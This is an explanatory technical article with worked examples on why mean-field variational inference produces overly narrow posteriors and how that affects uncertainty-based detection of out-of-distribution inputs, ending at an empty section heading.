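# Why approximate variational inference tends to underestimate model uncertainty, and what this means for detecting unfamiliar inputs

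## What is model uncertainty, and how could it flag an unfamiliar input?

Model uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right. Many settings of a model's parameters usually fit a finite set of observations about equally well, but they may give different predictions for a new input. Bayesian methods assign each setting a probability and use the spread of the predictions to measure how strongly the data support any one prediction.

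Much of the practical interest in model uncertainty concerns inputs unlike the training data. A classifier assigns one of its classes to any input, often with high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. If the plausible models disagree widely on such inputs, that disagreement could flag them for a person to handle. Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for large networks, and variational inference is one of the main ways to approximate it. The distributions it produces tend to be narrower than the exact ones.

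### A line through three points

A straight-line model is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the unknown function be f(x) = a + bx, and let each observation y equal f(x) plus random noise of variance 1. The analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. In the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) give the intercept a and the slope b independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. With the same priors, suppose the data are y = 2, 3 and 4 at x = 1, 2 and 3.

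The likelihood is the probability density of those observations for a given a and b. It is highest for the line 1 + x, which passes through all three points. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after seeing the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here w stands for all the parameters and D for the data. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior sum to one. For the line, everything stays Gaussian and the posterior can be computed exactly. Its mean is 0.625 for the intercept and 1.083 for the slope, so the prior has pulled the intercept toward zero and barely changed the slope. The variances have dropped from 1 to 0.625 for the intercept and 0.167 for the slope. The posterior also has a covariance of −0.25 between the two parameters, which the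 prior lacked, because a line with a higher intercept needs a smaller slope to pass near the same three points.

A non-Bayesian method would now pick one line and predict with it. The Bayesian method averages the predictions of all lines, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

The height of the line at x then has a normal distribution with variance 0.625 − 0.5x + 0.167x². This is the predictive variance, the variance in the model's output caused by uncertainty about the parameters, excluding observation noise. At x = 2, in the middle of the data, it is 0.29. At x = 10 it is 12.3, a standard deviation of about 3.5. The term −0.5x comes entirely from the covariance between intercept and slope. The variance depends only on the prior, the noise level and the positions of the training inputs, not on the observed y values. This gives some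 hope that the predictive variance could help tell whether a new input lies near the old ones.

### What more data can and cannot remove

With a million more observations, we could estimate the line almost exactly, yet each new y would still scatter around it with variance 1. That scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness that more data would not remove. Uncertainty about a and b is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no way to find out the result of the toss in advance.

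The division between noise and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and on what the data record. Two classes may overlap when a single feature describes them but separate cleanly once a second feature is available, so what looked like noise becomes something the model can learn. Collecting more of the same data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) points out that some of it persists however large the sample grows and can be reduced only by a richer source of information.

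The phrase "model uncertainty" has two meanings. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it only for doubt about whether the chosen class of models is right, such as whether a straight line was a sensible choice. Most writing on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, uses it for doubt about the parameters within the class, making it a synonym of epistemic uncertainty. The second meaning is the relevant one for variational inference, which approximates a posterior over parameters. That posterior gives no information about whether the whole class is wrong.

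### Scores for disagreement

Averaging over the posterior can hide the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of completely unknown bias. The averaged probability of heads is one half for both, although only the second involves ignorance about the coin's bias. Separating out the epistemic uncertainty requires looking at the individual models before averaging them.

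For regression the tool is the law of total variance, which *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits in this use to Depeweg and colleagues (2018):

$$\operatorname{Var}[y\mid x,D]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\operatorname{Var}[y\mid x,w]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{w}\big[\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Both outer operations are taken over the posterior. The epistemic term is the predictive variance already computed for the line, so the total is 1 + 0.29 at x = 2 and 1 + 12.3 at x = 10. When a model is too complicated for a formula, we can estimate the epistemic term by drawing parameter settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and taking the variance of their mean predictions.

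For classification the usual scores come from information theory. The entropy of a distribution over classes, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Mutual information subtracts from it the average entropy of the individual models' predictions:

$$I(y;w\mid x,D)=H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]\Big]$$

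Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at this formula while studying how to choose the next example to label. They wanted the label that would most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Computing that reduction directly requires entropies over a large parameter space for every candidate input and every possible label. They observed that the expected reduction equals the mutual information between label and parameters, which requires only entropies over the few possible outputs. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, since it picks out inputs where individual parameter settings make confident predictions that disagree, so the average prediction is uncertain.

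Suppose a posterior contains two equally probable models, and the task is to tell a handwritten 7 from a 1. The scores, in bits, are as follows.

| Probability of "7", first model | Probability of "7", second model | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
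| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Predictive entropy cannot distinguish the first row from the second. The first is a smudged digit to which both models assign even odds, and no amount of training would help. In the second, the models contradict each other, so the data have not determined the answer. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that an alarm based on predictive entropy will flag every ambiguous but ordinary image. Mutual information stays at zero for those images, which is why it is the standard score for model disagreement. Smith and Gal also show that another common score, the variance of the class probabilities across models, is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

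Mutual information has weaknesses too. In the third row, two models favour different digits, yet the score is close to zero because neither favours its digit strongly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists this underestimate among the known criticisms, along with proposals that compare the models pair by pair instead. Mutual information can also never exceed predictive entropy, so it must be low when the averaged prediction is confident. If all the plausible models assign an unfamiliar input to the same class with near certainty, as in the fourth row, both scores will be close to zero.

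### Disagreement as an alarm

Using these scores to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that the models the posterior favours agree on inputs like the training data and disagree on other inputs, as D'Angelo and Henning (2021) explain in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Many authors largely take this for granted. Gillis and Trappenberg, for instance, count Bayesian methods as detectors because they expect epistemic uncertainty to peak on unfamiliar inputs. The training data enforce agreement on similar inputs, because parameter settings that fit the data badly receive little posterior probability. Nothing comparable enforces disagreement on other inputs, which depends on the prior and the kind of model. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that neural networks provide it.

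There is one well-understood case in which the assumption holds. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, defined so that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. The Bayesian line is itself a GP, with kernel 1 + xx′. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called squared exponential, depends only on the distance between the inputs:

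$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale ℓ is roughly how far one must move before the function can change much. Given training inputs and noise of variance σ², the posterior variance of the function at a new input x\* has an exact formula:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*)]=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

K holds the kernel values among the training inputs, and the vector k\* holds those between x\* and each training input. With the RBF kernel the first term equals 1 everywhere, so uncertainty starts out the same for all inputs. The second term is how much the data reduce the variance, and it shrinks to zero as x\* moves away from them. With a single noise-free observation at x = 0 and ℓ = 1, the variance is 1 − exp(−x²), which is zero at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of one half, 0.63 at a distance of one and 0.98 at a distance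 of two. D'Angelo and Henning describe the variance loosely as a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around x\*. High variance therefore indicates an unfamiliar input, whether it lies in a gap between clusters of data or beyond them.

An unfamiliar input is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The term has no generally accepted mathematical definition. D'Angelo and Henning use it for points that are improbable under the distribution of the training inputs or fall outside its range. Experimenters usually treat held-out examples from the training dataset as familiar and examples from another dataset as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of scenes from another dataset as the unfamiliar inputs.

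A detector computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. To compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the fraction of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the fraction of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

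AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive factor leaves it unchanged, even though far fewer inputs may then cross a threshold fixed beforehand. The digit classifier at the start of this section also shows that scores can rank inputs well when their values are misleading. It gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, as if it had recognised a digit, but real digits tended to score higher still, and the top probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score, which uses no posterior, as a baseline for other detectors, and it is still used as one.

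AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

### Approximating a posterior that nobody can compute

The obstacle to doing all this exactly is the evidence, the denominator in Bayes' rule:

$$p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

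For the line, this integral has a closed form, but for most models it does not. Brute force quickly becomes impractical because trying ten values for each of d parameters takes 10^d evaluations, and a modern network has millions of parameters or more. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) show in *Variational Inference* that the difficulty arises even in a modest model that sorts n observations into K clusters, where the exact evidence is a sum of Kⁿ terms.

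Variational inference (VI) replaces the integral with an optimisation. One chooses a family of manageable distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the direction called reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w)-\log p(w\mid D)\big]$$

The reverse KL divergence, KL(q||p), is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also asymmetric, so the forward KL, KL(p||q), generally has a different value and a different minimiser. Variational inference uses the reverse direction partly because it is convenient, as the Edinburgh lecture notes *Variational objectives and KL Divergence* explain. The forward KL requires an average over the posterior, which is intractable, whereas the reverse KL averages over q, which is easy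 to sample from.

The reverse KL still contains the posterior, and with it the evidence. Writing log p(w|D) as log p(D|w) + log p(w) − log p(D), by Bayes' rule, isolates the troublesome part and leads to an identity on which the whole method depends:

$$\log p(D)=\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

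ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, because the KL term in the identity cannot be negative and so the ELBO cannot exceed the log evidence. The first part of the ELBO is larger when q concentrates on parameters that explain the data, and the second part penalises q for straying from the prior. Neither part involves p(D). The log evidence does not depend on q, so every gain in the ELBO reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. An optimiser can therefore move q closer to the posterior without evaluating the posterior. The remaining divergence is unknown, however, because it is the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence, which has not been computed.

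How close q can come depends on the family. The most common choice is the mean-field family, in which all parameters are independent:

$$q(w)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}q_i(w_i)$$

With Gaussian factors, the mean-field distribution is a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix. It needs 2d numbers, a mean and a variance for each parameter, which is twice as many numbers as the network has weights. A normal distribution with a full covariance matrix needs d means and d(d+1)/2 variances and covariances. For the line, that is four numbers against five, but for a network with a million weights it is two million against about 500 billion. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, cite this linear growth as a reason for the mean-field family's popularity, but a mean-field distribution cannot represent any correlation between parameters.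 In the example of the line, the one number it leaves out is the covariance of −0.25.

Measuring how much an approximation like this distorts the posterior requires something close to the exact posterior for comparison. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over a surface shaped by the posterior density. It uses only the product of likelihood and prior and the gradient of that product, so it doesn't need the evidence, and given enough time its samples follow the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on an image classifier and a text classifier using 512 of Google's specialised TPU processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. When they compared separate runs, 91% of the predicted probabilities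 on the image task and 98% on the text task met a common standard of agreement, but some individual weights fell far short of it. HMC is therefore a better reference for what a Bayesian network predicts than for the distribution of any particular weight.

The other reference is theoretical. Under suitable priors, a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. The kernel depends on the architecture and on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. For regression with Gaussian noise, the exact formula above gives the posterior of that process without sampling or a variational family. An infinitely wide network is an idealisation, but D'Angelo and Henning compared the limit with HMC on small two-dimensional problems and found that networks of moderate width already had a similar pattern of predictive uncertainty.

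## Why does a mean-field approximation come out too narrow?

For the line through three points, variational inference selects a mean-field distribution q with variances of 0.25 for the intercept and 0.067 for the slope, only 40% of the exact values of 0.625 and 0.167. These variances are too small because q treats the parameters as independent and is chosen to minimize the reverse KL divergence KL(q||p). Independence alone would not shrink them, since an independent distribution could still have the exact variances.

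When the posterior is Gaussian, a little algebra shows exactly how a mean-field approximation comes out too narrow. The posterior is Gaussian in any regression that is linear in its parameters, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of known variance. In many other models, under some regularity conditions, it becomes closer to Gaussian as data accumulate (Westling and McCormick, 2019, *Beyond prediction*).

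### Minimising the divergence

Let the posterior p have mean μ and covariance matrix S. The diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ is the marginal variance of parameter i, meaning its variance on its own. Let q have mean m and independent components with variances v₁ to v_d. The inverse of the covariance matrix, Λ = S⁻¹, is called the precision matrix, and the posterior density is easiest to write in terms of it:

$$\log p(w\mid D)=-\tfrac12 (w-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda\,(w-\mu)-\tfrac12\log|S|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

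The reverse KL is the average under q of log q − log p. The average of log q is easy, since it is minus the entropy of q and depends only on the variances. The average of log p requires the average of the quadratic term. Writing w − μ as (w − m) + (m − μ) splits it into a part that depends on the means and a sum over pairs of parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(w-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda(w-\mu)\big]=(m-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda(m-\mu)+\sum_{i,j}\Lambda_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[(w_i-m_i)(w_j-m_j)\big]$$

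The parameters are independent under q, so the expectation in the sum is zero whenever i and j differ. When they coincide it is vᵢ. The off-diagonal entries of Λ therefore vanish from the sum, and the divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\Big[(m-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda(m-\mu)+\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}v_i-\sum_i\log v_i+\log|S|-d\Big]$$

Only the first term contains m. Because Λ is positive definite, that term is positive unless m = μ, so q has exactly the right mean. For the variances, setting the derivative to zero gives

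$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial v_i}=\tfrac12\Big(\Lambda_{ii}-\frac1{v_i}\Big)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_i=\frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}$$

The second derivative, 1/(2vᵢ²), is positive, so this is a minimum. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, derive the result in much the same way. The precisions of q equal the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, called marginal precisions, so Margossian and colleagues describe the solution as precision matching. For the line, these entries are 4 and 15, which gives the variances 1/4 and 1/15 quoted above.

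Allowing q to have some other shape would not help. Blei and colleagues give a general formula for the best distribution of one parameter when the distributions of the others stay fixed:

$$q_i^*(w_i)\propto\exp\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{-i}\big[\log p(w_i\mid w_{-i},D)\big]\Big\}$$

Here w₋ᵢ stands for all the parameters except wᵢ, and the average runs over their distributions under q. If the posterior is Gaussian, the log density inside the brackets is

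$$\log p(w_i\mid w_{-i},D)=-\tfrac12\Lambda_{ii}(w_i-\mu_i)^2-(w_i-\mu_i)\sum_{j\ne i}\Lambda_{ij}(w_j-\mu_j)+\text{const}$$

This is a quadratic in wᵢ with curvature Λᵢᵢ, whatever values the other parameters take, so averaging over them can shift its centre but not change its curvature. The best factor is therefore a Gaussian with variance 1/Λᵢᵢ, even though the approximation assumed only independence.

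### As if the other parameters were known

It remains to compare 1/Λᵢᵢ with the true marginal variance Sᵢᵢ. With two parameters the inverse is short enough to write down, as in an appendix to *LR-GLM* (2019):

$$S=\begin{bmatrix}a&b\\b&c\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{1}{ac-b^2}\begin{bmatrix}c&-b\\-b&a\end{bmatrix},\qquad \frac1{\Lambda_{11}}=a-\frac{b^2}{c}=a\,(1-r^2)$$

In the last expression, r = b/√(ac) is the correlation between the two parameters. The approximate variance is the true variance, a, multiplied by 1 − r². For the line, r² is 0.6, so the approximate variance is 40% of the true one. The sign of the correlation makes no difference.

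The appendix covers a different method, the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior using the curvature there. For a Gaussian posterior, the matrix of curvatures is the precision matrix Λ. A common shortcut is to discard the off-diagonal entries of Λ before inverting it, which gives the same variances as mean-field variational inference. With this shortcut, both methods make the same error because they invert the diagonal entries of Λ, whereas the true marginal variances are the diagonal entries of Λ⁻¹.

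For any number of parameters the argument uses the Schur complement, a quantity that appears when one inverts a matrix in blocks. Let sᵢ be the vector of covariances between wᵢ and each of the other parameters, and let S₋ᵢ be the covariance matrix of those others. Then

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}=S_{ii}-s_i^{\top}S_{-i}^{-1}s_i$$

The matrix S₋ᵢ⁻¹ is positive definite, so the amount subtracted is never negative, and it is zero only if every entry of sᵢ is zero. Westling and McCormick conclude that the mean-field variance never exceeds the true variance, and that the two are equal only for a parameter uncorrelated with all the others. The proof covers every parameter of a Gaussian posterior, but Margossian and Saul found exceptions for individual parameters of non-Gaussian posteriors.

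The subtracted quantity also has a statistical meaning. It is the part of the variance of wᵢ that one could predict from the other parameters. What remains is the conditional variance, the spread that wᵢ would still have if one knew all the others exactly. Margossian and colleagues make this the basis of a second proof, which they offer because the algebraic ones give little intuition. It applies the law of total variance to the posterior itself:

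$$S_{ii}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(w_i\mid w_{-i})\big]}_{=\,1/\Lambda_{ii}}+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[w_i\mid w_{-i}]\big)$$

Of the two parts of wᵢ's variance, q keeps only the conditional variance. It leaves out the other part, which measures how far the best guess for wᵢ moves as the remaining parameters range over their plausible values.

In the line example, if the slope were known exactly, each of the three observations would directly measure the intercept with noise variance 1, and the prior would contribute as much information as one more observation. The intercept's variance would then be 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, the value q assigns to it. But the slope is unknown, and a different slope would imply a different intercept, so the true variance is 0.625. Likewise, if the intercept were known, the slope's variance would be 1/(1 + 1² + 2² + 3²) = 1/15.

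The optimisation procedure offers another view of the omission. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) works through a case with two unknowns, y₁ and y₂, and one observation x. Suppose that x is the sum of the two plus noise, and that the noise and both priors have variance 1. Each factor of the best mean-field distribution then has variance 1/2, and the means satisfy

$$m_1=\tfrac12(x-m_2),\qquad m_2=\tfrac12(x-m_1)$$

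One can solve these equations by updating m₁ and m₂ in turn. Starting from m₂ = 0, the updates give m₁ = x/2, m₂ = x/4, m₁ = 3x/8 and m₂ = 5x/16, and both means converge to x/3, the exact posterior mean of each unknown. Each update uses the other factor's mean but not its variance, so the estimate of y₁ is the same as if y₂ were known to equal m₂. The true marginal variance of y₁ is 2/3, because y₂ is uncertain and any error in it must show up in y₁ with the opposite sign.

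### Two weights that the data cannot tell apart

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, illustrate the effect with a regression on two inputs that always take equal values. The version below uses round numbers so that it is easy to check by hand. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and let the two weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. All nine observations are at the input (1, 1)/√2, which is at distance 1 from the origin.

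In linear regression with these variances, the posterior precision matrix is the identity matrix, which comes from the prior, plus xxᵀ for each observation. Every observation here adds one half to each of the four entries, so

$$\Lambda=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}+9\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5.5&4.5\\4.5&5.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad S=\Lambda^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}0.55&-0.45\\-0.45&0.55\end{bmatrix}$$

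The true marginal variance of each weight is 0.55. The mean-field variance is 1/5.5 = 0.18, a third as large.

The covariance is −0.45 because the data constrain only the sum of the weights. At the training input the model's output is (w₁ + w₂)/√2, so the nine observations contain no information about their difference. The posterior variance of (w₁ + w₂)/√2 is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, while that of (w₁ − w₂)/√2 remains at its prior value of 1. If w₁ is larger than expected, w₂ is therefore probably smaller by about the same amount.

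In the plane of the two weights, the exact posterior's one-standard-deviation contour is an ellipse. Its long axis points along (1, −1), the direction that the data leave undetermined, and reaches 1 from the centre. Its short axis points along (1, 1) and reaches 0.32. The mean-field contour is a circle of radius 0.43, so it is much narrower than the ellipse along (1, −1) and wider along (1, 1). The extra width along (1, 1) affects the model's predictions.

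The two curves cross at four points, all on the coordinate axes through the mean. Moving along an axis changes one weight and holds the other at its mean, so the distance to the ellipse in that direction is the conditional standard deviation, which q matches. Turner, Berkes and Sahani point out the same crossing for a time-series model in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*.

The area inside a contour is proportional to the square root of the covariance matrix's determinant. The determinant is 0.100 for the exact posterior and 0.033 for the mean-field distribution, so the circle encloses 57% of the area of the ellipse. The approximation therefore understates the overall volume as well as the variance of each weight.

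Odgers and colleagues explain these variances without conditioning, by expressing both in terms of the posterior's variances along the axes of its ellipse, which are 0.1 and 1 here. The true marginal variance of a weight is a weighted arithmetic mean of these, and the mean-field variance is a weighted harmonic mean with the same weights. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 0.55 and the harmonic mean is 2/(1/0.1 + 1/1) = 0.18. A harmonic mean cannot exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean, and small values dominate it, so the posterior's narrowest direction almost entirely determines the width of q. If the variance along (1, −1) were 1,000 instead of 1, the true variance of each weight would be about 500, but the mean-field variance would rise only to 0.2.

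### What the objective trades off

Two terms in the reverse KL depend on the width of q. The term ½ΣΛᵢᵢvᵢ penalises q for putting probability where the posterior density is low, so it favours a narrow q. The term −½Σ log vᵢ is minus the entropy of q, up to a constant, so it favours a wide q. Entropy is the measure of spread introduced earlier for classes, applied here to a continuous distribution. Without this entropy term, the optimal q would be a single point at the posterior mean.

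In the two-weight example, if both weights have variance v, the terms are 5.5v and −log v, and the divergence is their sum minus 2.15.

| Variance v of each weight under q | Penalty for low posterior density | Penalty for being narrow | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.18 (mean-field optimum) | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 (true marginal variance) | 3.03 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
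| 1.00 (prior variance) | 5.50 | 0.00 | 3.35 |

Doubling v reduces the penalty for narrowness by log 2, or 0.69, but doubles the penalty for low density. Increasing v toward 0.18 therefore lowers the divergence, and increasing it further raises the divergence. At the correct variance of 0.55, the divergence is nearly three times its minimum.

The penalty for matching the marginal variances is high because q is round. As Blei and colleagues explain with a similar picture, a circle that wide has to spread into regions where the posterior has little mass. It has a standard deviation of 0.74 in every direction, while the posterior's is 1 along (1, −1) but only 0.32 along (1, 1). An elongated q could widen along (1, −1) alone, but the independence assumption rules out that shape.

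At the optimum each product Λᵢᵢvᵢ equals 1, so their sum cancels the −d in the formula for the divergence. What is left is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\log|S|-\tfrac12\sum_i\log v_i=H(p)-H(q)$$

Margossian and Saul draw two conclusions from this identity. First, because a KL divergence is never negative, q never has higher entropy than the posterior, and it has lower entropy unless the posterior's parameters are uncorrelated. Second, the smallest divergence a mean-field Gaussian can reach equals the posterior's entropy minus its own. Turner and colleagues interpret this difference as the logarithm of a ratio of volumes. For the two weights, the volumes are areas, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.55, the optimal divergence in the table.

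The entropy falls by less than the shrinkage of the variances alone would suggest, because removing the correlations raises it. Margossian and Saul call the reduction of the variances shrinkage and the removal of the correlations delinkage. Delinkage raises the entropy because a correlated distribution is more concentrated than an independent one with the same marginal variances. In the example, the exact posterior has an entropy of 1.69 nats. An independent Gaussian with the correct variances of 0.55 would have an entropy of 2.24 nats, which is 0.55 too high. Shrinking both variances to 0.18 then lowers the entropy by 1.11, to 1.13 nats.

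An independent distribution with the correct variances is thus too spread out overall, and the one that minimises KL(q||p) is too compact. This objective measures how well q matches the posterior as a whole, not how accurate the marginal variances are. Other objectives balance overall spread against marginal variances differently, and some recover the marginal variances.

### More correlation, less variance

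For two parameters, the factor 1 − r² has a fairly small effect at moderate correlations. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by 9%, and one of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. But at a correlation of 0.9 only 19% of the variance is left, and at 0.99 only 2%.

Data can push the correlation towards these extremes. In the two-weight example, n observations at the same input give a correlation of −n/(n + 2). The true marginal variance is (1 + n/2)/(1 + n), and the mean-field variance is 2/(n + 2).

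| Observations | Correlation r | True variance of each weight | Mean-field variance | Ratio, 1 − r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 9 | −0.82 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 100 | −0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Before any data arrive, the posterior equals the prior, in which the weights are independent, so the mean-field approximation is exact. As observations accumulate, each weight's true variance levels off at one half, because no number of measurements of the sum can determine the individual weights. The mean-field variance keeps falling towards zero. With 100 observations, the approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.14, but the correct value is 0.71. Someone who interpreted the weights as two separate effects would wrongly conclude that the data had determined both precisely.

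The two inputs in this example always move together, so the regression cannot determine their separate effects, and the exact posterior represents that uncertainty correctly. If the inputs in the nine observations had been uncorrelated and centred on the origin, the precision matrix would have been diagonal and the mean-field variances would have been exact. How much uncertainty is lost therefore depends on how the training inputs are arranged, as well as on the approximation.

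The loss of variance can be severe in time series, where strong correlation is normal. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, consider a hidden quantity that at each step equals λ times its previous value plus fresh noise of variance σ². Here λ and σ² are fixed, and only the hidden values are unknown. The quantity's long-run variance is σ²/(1 − λ²), which is large when λ is near 1 because old disturbances die away slowly. A mean-field approximation treats the steps as independent. Apart from what the observation at a given step contributes, it gives the hidden value there a variance of σ²/(1 + λ²), the variance that would remain if the values just before and after it were known exactly. This is smaller even than σ², the variance that remains when only the preceding value is known.

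With uninformative observations, the approximate variance is about 10% of the true variance at λ = 0.9 and 1% at λ = 0.99. Models of this kind are useful when neighbouring steps carry information about one another, so λ is usually close to 1. Turner and colleagues remark that an ideal approximation would give larger uncertainty where it was likely to be less accurate. The mean-field variance is instead smallest where the approximation is poorest. The problem can't be detected from q alone, because q contains no correlations and so gives no indication of how strong the missing ones were.

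## What do the standard textbooks say, and where does their account fall short?

Textbooks usually illustrate how variational inference can underestimate uncertainty with two pictures. In one, a mean-field approximation forms a small circle inside the long, thin ellipse of a correlated Gaussian posterior. In the other, a single Gaussian sits on one peak of a posterior that has two. Both pictures are accurate, but they show different failures with different remedies. Writers who merge them often wrongly conclude that variational inference always underestimates variance.

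### The books

In chapter 33 of *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay (2003) asserts that variational approximations tend to be more compact than the true distribution, and he sets an exercise to check this for a correlated Gaussian in two dimensions. When the approximation is round, minimising the reverse KL, KL(q||p), gives it a variance equal to the harmonic mean from the two-weight example, while minimising the forward KL, KL(p||q), gives the arithmetic mean, which is the true marginal variance.

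Exercise 33.6 covers a practical consequence for importance sampling, which draws samples from q and weights each one by p/q to correct for the difference between the distributions. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge cite the exercise when warning that a variational fit generally works badly as q. Where q is much smaller than p, the weights become enormous, so a few samples dominate the result.

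Bishop (2006) gives the fullest account, in section 10.1.2 of *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*. He derives the precision-matching rule for a correlated Gaussian and says that, as a general result, factorised approximations tend to be too compact. In the same section, he fits one Gaussian to a two-peaked distribution. Minimising KL(p||q) gives a broad Gaussian covering both peaks, while KL(q||p) has a separate minimum at each peak.

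Murphy's *Machine Learning* (2012) compares the two directions of the KL divergence in section 21.2.2, using both pictures and calling the reverse KL "zero-forcing". His *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023) covers the two directions in chapter 5 and variational inference in chapter 10. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) uses only the two-peaked picture in section 3.13 and returns to the direction of the divergence in chapter 19, on approximate inference. From that book alone, a reader could easily think that q comes out too narrow only when the posterior has several peaks.

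The review by Blei and colleagues covers the correlated Gaussian in section 2.3 and posteriors with many peaks in section 2.5. It gives two explanations for the low variance. Section 1 calls it a consequence of the objective function, while section 2.3 calls it a common effect of the mean-field family. The low variance requires both the objective and the family. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted to a Gaussian posterior with the same objective, recovers every variance exactly.

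### What zero-forcing means

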